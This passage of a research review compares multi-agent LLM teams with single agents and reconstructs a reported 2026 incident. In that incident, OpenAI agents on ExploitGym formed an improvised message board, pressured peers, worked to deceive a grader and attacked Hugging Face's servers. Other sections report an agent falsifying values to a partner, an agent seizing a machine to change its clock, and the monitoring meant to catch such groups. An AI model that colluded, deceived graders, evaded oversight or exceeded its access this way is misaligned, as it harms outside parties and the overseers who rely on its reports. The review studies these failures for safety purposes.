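| Decentralised team | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid team | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The formula predicted that the hybrid team would be the best for all three models, but it was not the best for any of them. The 15 predicted success rates were off by 7.7 points on average. Guessing any single number between 35% and 49% for all 15 would have been more accurate.

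The 45% rule did better than the full formula. The best team beat the single agent by 14 points with both Gemini models, which were well below the 45% threshold, and by only 3 points with GPT-5.2, which was at the threshold. Independent teams also beat single agents with both Gemini models, so even the task-level amplification of 1.18 does not hold for every model. Several newer generations have since replaced most of the models in the study, and this test of the formula covers only three models and one benchmark.

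### A test with newer models and customers

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in a different setting, customer service, with models that included Gemini 3 Flash and two small Qwen3.5 models. Either a single agent or a centralised team of three served a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. In the team, an orchestrator spoke to the customer, a second agent used the company's database and a third advised on company policy. The researchers published their plan in advance and limited the number of tokens the team could write, based on the single agent's use. Each combination of model and company had 50 tasks, each attempted three times.

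The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the researchers' basic checks, and tied in the other. Its success rate was 28 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44. In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

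The adviser did not measurably reduce the improper database changes it was supposed to prevent, and the team more often ran out of tokens or failed to act.

This is strong evidence against that team, but weaker evidence against the rule. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and when it ordered a change to records, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had planned to fix such a problem and repeat the experiment, but reported the original design instead. The one tie also became a 10-point gain for the team when a different model played the customer. The data are consistent with the benefit of a team falling steeply, staying the same or even rising as single agents improve.

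Across a wider set of experiments, teams seem to do only modestly worse than single agents on average. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared results from nine studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues. Teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single-agent baselines that could sample several answers or had a similar budget. On average, teams scored lower in eight of the studies and higher in one. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these the team no longer scored higher when the model could answer several times.

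## Failures to combine knowledge and work

A team can fail even when every agent is right about what it knows and none gives way to its peers. Miscoordination is a failure to combine the agents' knowledge and work. Conformity can make an agent give up a right answer, but in miscoordination the agents may never have had one, because none had enough information to find it alone.

Suppose three agents must choose between two suppliers, X and Y. X has two advantages, and all three agents know both. Y has three advantages, but each agent knows a different one. The agents reason correctly and don't influence one another. Each counts two points for X and one for Y, so they vote unanimously for X. An agent with all the facts would count three points for Y and two for X.

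### Knowledge that stays with one agent

Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, and Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985 to study human groups. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned it into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. In one task, four agents choose a place of refuge. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, where the hotels have supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent has one further fact:

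- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out West City, and the facts about the truck and the fire together rule out East Town. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. No single fact rules out either place, and the agents aren't told in the instructions that they have different information.

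Li and colleagues found that, across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best groups, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, which was 31 points below the same model given all the facts. Discussion usually improved accuracy, which was between 8% and 22% beforehand. But the agents tended to favour the same wrong option initially, and those in the weaker groups often agreed on it before any agent had mentioned the decisive facts.

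People also find these tasks difficult. On three of them, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for a single agent with all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1.

HiddenBench does not show how often ordinary work has this structure. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them.

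The evidence that larger groups do worse is also weak. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points with three agents and by less than one point with seven, but it helped groups of six more than groups of five, and there were only five tasks for each group size above four. Accuracy was lower after 20 rounds than after 15, but the difference could be due to chance. *Consilience* (2026), a later paper on hidden profiles, claims only that adding agents or rounds does not guarantee better reasoning.

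### What made agents share

Li and colleagues tested several remedies on 18 of the tasks. The table shows how often groups of four agents were right.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% | not tested |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Every agent's facts go into its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% | not tested |

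In the structured exchange, each agent spends two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, it summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

Giving the agents all the facts nearly eliminated the failures, which suggests that their main difficulty was sharing facts rather than using them. Prompting them to share was less effective. GPT-4.1 agents told to share all their information reached only 46.7% on the three hand-made tasks.

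The table probably exaggerates the gains, because free discussion scored higher over all 65 tasks, at about 34% for GPT-4.1, 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39% for Flash-Lite. The researchers chose 15 of the 18 tasks at random, and a random sample is unlikely to be so much harder for all three models, so something else about the procedure may have differed. The structured exchange still scored much higher than free discussion did over all 65 tasks.

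A more serious limitation is that the leading option in a hidden-profile task is wrong by design, so asking for objections to it nearly always helps. When the shared facts point to the right answer, the same request might lead a group away from it. Even on HiddenBench, objections did not help every model. In a test on a few tasks, telling one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

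Agents can also easily share all their information when each has only a few sentences of it. If each agent has read hundreds of pages, sending everything to everyone would lose the advantage of separate context windows.

### Code that does not fit together

In programming, agents can exchange plenty of messages and still produce work that does not combine. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program. The agents could message each other at any time but could not see each other's code. At the end, a program merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. In the single-agent baseline, one agent added both features. These success rates follow from the published counts:

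| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| All five | 31.9% | 17.1% |

Pairs therefore succeeded 46% less often than single agents. The paper also reports losses of 30%, 41% and about 50%, partly because it measures the loss in different ways. The 41% figure, for example, weights all difficulty levels equally.

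Limited computation is unlikely to explain the loss, since each agent could take up to 100 actions and raising the limit did not help. But the single agent had the advantage of knowing both features, working on one copy of the program and being able to test everything together. In the pairs, no agent could inspect or repair the merged program. Human programmers can usually look at a colleague's unfinished code, so the experiment measures the loss from dividing work under unusually strict separation. The researchers also chose features likely to conflict, and their own reference solutions did so in 77.3% of tasks.

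A smaller test on 46 tasks found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, error accumulation explains some of the decline. A 68.6% chance of getting two features right corresponds to about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four. The observed rates are lower, so extra features alone would not explain the whole decline.

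### Messages about where, not what

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages. The average success rate was 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages therefore did not cause pairs to do worse than single agents, but they did not make up for the divided work either.

Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary merge, agents succeeded at 10.7% of tasks when they could send messages and 8.6% when they couldn't. But on average this advantage disappeared once the researchers used two further automatic methods of resolving conflicts, one that kept both agents' edits and another that used a small language model.

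In one failure, two agents were extending a function that groups items, for example users by city. One was adding an option to distinguish capital letters from small ones, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. They agreed on where the code should go without agreeing on what it should do. The first agent's option was supposed to be off by default, but the second agent reported it as on, and neither noticed the discrepancy.

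To find the causes of failure, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three categories:

- **Expectation (42%):** an agent clearly describes its work, but its partner proceeds as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent does not do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at certain lines and reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged program.
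- **Communication (26%):** agents do not exchange the information they need, as when one asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no reply.

With only 50 runs, each percentage has a margin of error of 12 to 14 points, so the order of the categories is uncertain. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment about why a run failed.

These results fit Anthropic's 2025 advice against using teams for work whose parts depend heavily on one another. However, all five models date from 2025, and stronger ones may coordinate better.

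### Hand-offs between cooperating agents

*Agentic Microphysics* describes an earlier catalogue of risks that distinguishes miscoordination from conflict and collusion. The distinction is useful for the experiments by Huang and colleagues, because some of their agents shared a task and others could gain at one another's expense. Most of the experiments are small, and few have a single-agent baseline.

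In one cooperative experiment, a user gave a team of travel or trading agents an ambiguous request, such as a trip to Springfield, a name that several cities share. A front agent turned the request into instructions for the others. GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received such requests by itself, but the front agent in the team never did in three runs of each of four scenarios. For the Springfield trip, it picked one of the cities without asking which the user meant.

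Huang and colleagues conclude that being part of a team suppresses a model's ability to ask questions. But the front agent had received nothing from other agents when it wrote an itinerary without asking, so its instructions are a more likely cause. A single agent with the same instructions might have done the same. The later agents inherited the mistake and did not ask either, even where they could have noticed the ambiguity.

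In another team, an allocator divided the work on a market-research report for a new coffee shop among three workers. A language-model judge scored the duplication from 1 to 10 and found some in all 18 runs. Duplication was higher when the workers could read the user's original request as well as their own assignments. In that condition, the scores for a request that needed only two workers were 6, 7 and 8. Sharing more information helped the agents in HiddenBench, but here it probably made the boundaries between assignments less clear.

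An agent that seeks a compromise may also help. In a third experiment, three agents with conflicting cultural requirements planned a festival over ten rounds, while a fourth agent summarised their positions and scored their agreement from 0 to 10. Agreement rose above 8 in only one of three runs when the fourth agent only summarised and scored, but in all three runs when it also proposed compromises. The result is hard to interpret because the agent that proposed the compromises also scored the agreement.

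In a simulated warehouse, a packing agent lost points whenever it waited for a slower picking agent. A packer running Gemini 2.5 Flash did some of the picking in nine of ten runs, while one running GPT-4o-mini never did. Huang and colleagues count the packer's picking as a breakdown of roles, but it may be good coordination, since the packer was helping at the bottleneck.

### Competition for shared resources

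When agents have goals of their own, they can understand each other perfectly and still produce a bad result. Huang and colleagues had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. Each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total exceeded 20,

units received = units requested × (20 / total requested)².

If every agent requests 4 units, each receives 4. If one requests 8 and the others still request 4, that agent receives 5.6 and the others receive 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each receives only 2. An agent gets its largest share in that round by requesting 8, whatever the others do, so better communication alone would not remove the incentive.

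Incentives explain only part of the result. In one version, the agents' main goal was to keep the total within the limit, but they still exceeded it, though by less than agents that put their own work first. They saw reports of earlier allocations but had no way to agree on their next requests. A fixed rule giving each agent 4 units would have prevented the overload in every version.

In a second experiment, one agent knew the values of all the cells on a map and passed some of them to a partner. Both agents were supposed to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Over eight runs, 72 of the 128 values the informed agent reported were false. In one round, it reported a cell worth 2 as 1 and a cell worth 1 as 2. Its partner took the overvalued cell, and the informed agent took the better one. The team's total was 3, the same as if the agents had swapped cells, so this was a failure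 of honesty more than of coordination. The experiment had no version without the private goal, so it can't show how many of the false reports were ordinary mistakes.

Private incentives can also leave necessary work undone. In another test, three agents each had to claim one step of a three-step project. When two of the steps paid very little, all three runs ended with at least one step unclaimed, although the agents knew that the project would then fail. The alliances over cheap processor time, described earlier, are also competitive cases.

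### Communication, partners or division of work

The remedies suggest that these failures have different causes in different settings. In HiddenBench, agents succeeded once the facts were in the conversation, so the problem was mainly communication. Agents may not mention a fact because they do not suspect that their peers lack it. On the three hand-made tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 23.3% in ordinary discussion to 36.7%. The gain was modest, so awareness of the difference was not enough to solve the problem.

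In CooperBench, by contrast, agents could talk freely, but this barely helped. A single agent given both features to implement did much better, which suggests that dividing the work was the problem. Some tasks cannot be divided well, such as the sequential planning tasks on which teams did worst relative to single agents.

Remedies that change what agents can see have better support than those that rely on agents to keep commitments. Full disclosure, the simplest form of shared state, had the largest effect in HiddenBench. Explicit commitments are promising but less well tested. In CooperBench, 29.4% of pairs that began with a plan had conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% of those that didn't, and pairs that avoided conflicts named more files and line numbers. But Khatua and colleagues did not control which pairs had these habits, so better-coordinated pairs may simply plan more. They recommend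 that agents exchange exact function definitions and check that their work fits together before they finish, but did not test either measure separately.

How much an integrator helps depends on what it does. In HiddenBench, an extra agent that only summarised helped one model far more than the other. In CooperBench, the merge software resolved conflicting edits but could not repair incompatible designs. An agent that could edit and test the merged program would be a stronger remedy, and CooperBench would be a good place to test it. Researchers could first show each agent both feature descriptions, then let it read its partner's code, and finally add an agent to repair the merged program. The step that raised the success rate most would show whether pairs mainly lack knowledge of the task, knowledge of each other's work, or an agent responsible for the whole program.

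## Whether tests of one agent predict a group

Developers can test a team of agents they build, but agents can also form groups that nobody planned. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found one another during a test the company had designed to keep them apart. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Such an incident is hard to predict by testing agents one at a time, which is the usual practice.

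### The argument against relying on single-agent tests

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers test models mostly alone.
2. In use, many copies of a model interact.
3. Peers' messages are inputs that the tests did not contain.
4. A group's behaviour can change abruptly with its size or topology.

Together, they imply that a model can pass every test alone and still behave badly in a group. As Reid and colleagues put it, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Tests of one agent therefore leave open whether any particular group is dangerous.

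Copies may interact more often than developers intend, because anything that agents share can carry messages between them. Some tests, such as conformity experiments, already expose a model to messages from peers, but those messages are short and a researcher usually wrote them. There is also good evidence that a group's behavior can change abruptly as the group grows. In the naming game, large groups were certain to choose a word that small groups chose only slightly more often than the alternative. Whether a false claim dies out or persists can also depend on which agents read which others' messages.

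Size also matters because a larger group is more likely to include an agent that does something rare, which others may then join. Suppose that an agent leaves a message for other agents in one run out of 1,000, and that nine in ten agents that find such a message join in. A developer who tests 100 agents separately has only a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing a message. If 10,000 agents share a folder, at least one message is almost certain, and most of the agents that find it will join in. The extra messages come simply from running more agents, but agents join in only when they find another agent's message, so tests of isolated agents would never show this behavior.

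### A peer's message as another input

The best reply to this argument is that a peer's message is just another input, part of the history an agent bases each action on. A researcher who knew how a model responds to every possible history, and how the environment responds to every action, could calculate the probability of anything a group of copies of that model might do.

In simple settings, Flint et al. and De Marzo et al. both successfully used measurements of a single model's responses to predict how groups of its copies would behave.

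Even when tests of one agent can predict a group, the measurements have to be precise. In the worked example of De Marzo and colleagues' equation, agents could get stuck on the opinion they didn't favour if they chose their favourite 69% of the time when their peers were evenly divided, but not if they chose it 77% of the time. A researcher would need nearly 500 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of telling these two rates apart.

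**Long histories** make the table of responses impractical. An encounter in the naming game has four possible outcomes, because each of the two agents picks one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can therefore have

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

different memories. With ten remembered encounters, the number is about 1.4 million. With five encounters but ten words to choose from, it is about 10 billion. The transcripts from the July incident were often millions of tokens long.

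Researchers can avoid the table by summarising the history, for instance as the size of the majority, but they have to know which features matter. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed wrong peers about twice as often when the peers had the model's own group label as when they had another. A response measured without labels may therefore not apply to a group that gives itself a name. But when the models reasoned first, the rates were 8.1% and 5.6%, and neither differed significantly from the rate without labels. OpenAI's agents also reasoned before acting, so researchers would have had little reason to expect a strong group identity among them from these results.

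Tools let agents change what their peers can do. If one agent finds a password and shares it, the group's next step depends on that discovery. Measuring how agents respond to opinions does not capture this effect.

**New norms** are a problem because nobody can measure how a model responds to a convention before it exists.

A researcher could instead sample realistic histories, with messages from real copies of the model, but that requires running the group, so the calculation becomes a group test.

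### How the agents found one another

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the July incident from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

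OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

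The agents worked separately but installed software from the same store. On the evening of 8 July, one agent noticed that others were using the store. After concluding that its task was impossible, it left a request for help where they could see it. Other agents replied in the same place, which became a message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Copies of the same models had started another board by a different method about five hours earlier, but agents used it far less.

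Agents that found the board were often excited. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. They referred to one another as peers and to the group as "the collective" or "the swarm". About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Many agents passed parts of their assignments on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the newcomer.

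### Norms and a false belief

The group soon developed conventions for sharing work. An agent could "own" a file, put a hold on changes to it, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a higher-stakes plan, received no reply and went ahead.

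Chance affected which conventions spread. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently invented the same thing independently and received messages. Other agents copied the idea, and by 13 July the board contained over 19,000 mailbox messages. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

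Much of the group's effort rested on a false belief about how its answers would be checked. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers ExploitGym required without completing the tasks. But the paper that introduced the benchmark had led them to believe that an automated grader would check how they obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI did not use such a check, so the answers would have passed. The board's founder passed the belief in a grader to its successor, and the group started large projects to deceive the nonexistent grader. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, mainly as a search for information about the grader.

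This combines a shared error with an error cascade, because agents could get the false belief from the paper or from one another. The group did correct some other errors. When agents' working environments restarted unexpectedly, one agent blamed a lack of memory, but others reported counterexamples and the explanation lost support.

### Recruitment, pressure and dissent

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent running them. The main organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A peer told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The agent appears to have gone ahead.

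Soffer and colleagues cite the incident as an example of strong pressure to conform. The pressure in such exchanges is obvious, but its effect is harder to judge because many of these agents thought they were giving up little. They had already seen the answers to their tasks and believed that the grader would fail them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

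The reasons agents gave for joining the attack also had more to do with the test than with loyalty. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each agent:

| Apparent reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
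| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. Still, most agents in the table appear to have joined because they thought the attack might be useful, which is not by itself conformity.

Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists the agents' willingness to help as one of five things she had not expected. Agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and they did not seem to leave the work to others. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, agents left poorly paid steps of a project undone. Incentives may explain the difference, since a way to pass impossible tasks would have helped every agent that had such a task, and sharing it took little effort.

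Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". There was some dissent:

- One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.
- Another continued with the attack but avoided actions that could have disrupted Hugging Face's machines.
- A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. A peer vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent dropped the idea.

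The veto came from an agent with the same name as the one that had found the login details for Hugging Face, so it seems to have objected to one method and not to the attack itself. A search of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human. None did, and some agents reported problems to the board instead.

### What came from interaction

An agent doesn't need a group to break out of its task in this way. During training, OpenAI asked one agent to publish a post on a test website. The post had to show a particular time, but the website had no option for setting it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time. Other models also breached outside systems during tests in 2026, with no such group reported.

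About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Within hours, over 90% were. Copies of a model can make the same choice separately, but here many agents used a discovery they had received in a message. This is strong evidence that interaction increased participation.

Nobody has measured the size of this effect, because that would require running the same agents on the same tasks without any way to communicate. The agents that never found the board are a poor comparison group, because agents on the board more often had unsolvable tasks and OpenAI found that participation also rose with the amount of reasoning an agent was allowed. Wijk and colleagues judge that even very long-running agents would probably not have achieved some of the group's results alone, but they did not compare the group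 with a single-agent baseline.

Part of the tendency to form a group was already present in the individual model. OpenAI trains its models to communicate through an official tool when they work as a team. In rare cases, training also reinforced agents' use of improvised channels when that tool was off. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers.

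In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) sees "a culture of emergent cooperation" in the incident and worries that AI systems coordinate better than people. The agents organised themselves quickly, but they also overwrote one another's work, ignored holds and spent days trying to deceive a grader that did not exist. Their task may also have been unusually easy to share. When hundreds of agents search for a way to cheat, one success can help them all, whereas the pairs in CooperBench had to write two halves of a program that fit together.

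The account of the group is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

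### How to test a group

A test of a single agent might have revealed the first step. A researcher could have left a note from an invented peer in the software store and checked whether the agent replied. If half of agents replied, ten runs would miss the behaviour only 0.1% of the time. This supports the view that a peer's message is just another input, but somebody would have had to think of testing it. Cotra, who studies such risks professionally, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had started several others. The publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier typically involved single agents that edited tests or opened answer files.

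The note would not have revealed what a thousand agents would do once they had joined. For that, Reid and colleagues recommend testing a group in stages, each of which exposes the organisation to slightly more potential harm. Testing begins with simulations and continues into real use. At each stage, the organisation combines several kinds of evidence:

- simulations of the agents working together;
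- records of how the agents behave in practice;
- comparisons with suitable baselines;
- red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

Each method has weaknesses, so confidence should increase only when different methods agree. Reid and colleagues offer these methods as a toolkit to adapt, and they say the field has no mature standards.

Their guidance covers agents that a single organisation controls. OpenAI's agents met this condition, but OpenAI had not set them up as a team, so a company in the same position might not have thought to apply the guidance. The guidance also focuses more on unreliable models than on deceptive ones, whereas the agents in July were capable and set out to deceive a grader. A test for unplanned groups would have to start with a list of everything that supposedly separate agents share.

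OpenAI plans to expand its training and evaluations for interactions between agents, so that its models resist messages from unverified channels. It has also extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. According to OpenAI, the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate, so the estimate is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of group.

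In another test after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. If each agent in the earlier example became 100 times less likely to leave a message, doing so in one run out of 100,000 instead of one out of 1,000, the chance of at least one message among 10,000 agents would fall from near certainty to 9.5%. Among 100,000 agents, however, the chance would still be 63%. This calculation also does not account for how agents respond once a message appears.

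Predictions made in advance would give better evidence. Researchers could test a model alone and with scripted peers, predict how groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies would behave, and then run those groups in a sealed environment. They would run each group size several times, because the two boards show that similar agents can produce very different groups. If the predictions held for 10 agents but failed for 100, developers would know roughly at what size they needed to test the group itself. The same runs would show whether tests of small groups predict what larger ones do.

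The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposals for investigating incidents that testing misses. Investigators would ask whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Wijk and colleagues examined the collusion, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training and whether the remedies would work.

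Observing a group of agents helps only if someone acts on the findings. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages in the software store since May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store this way. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
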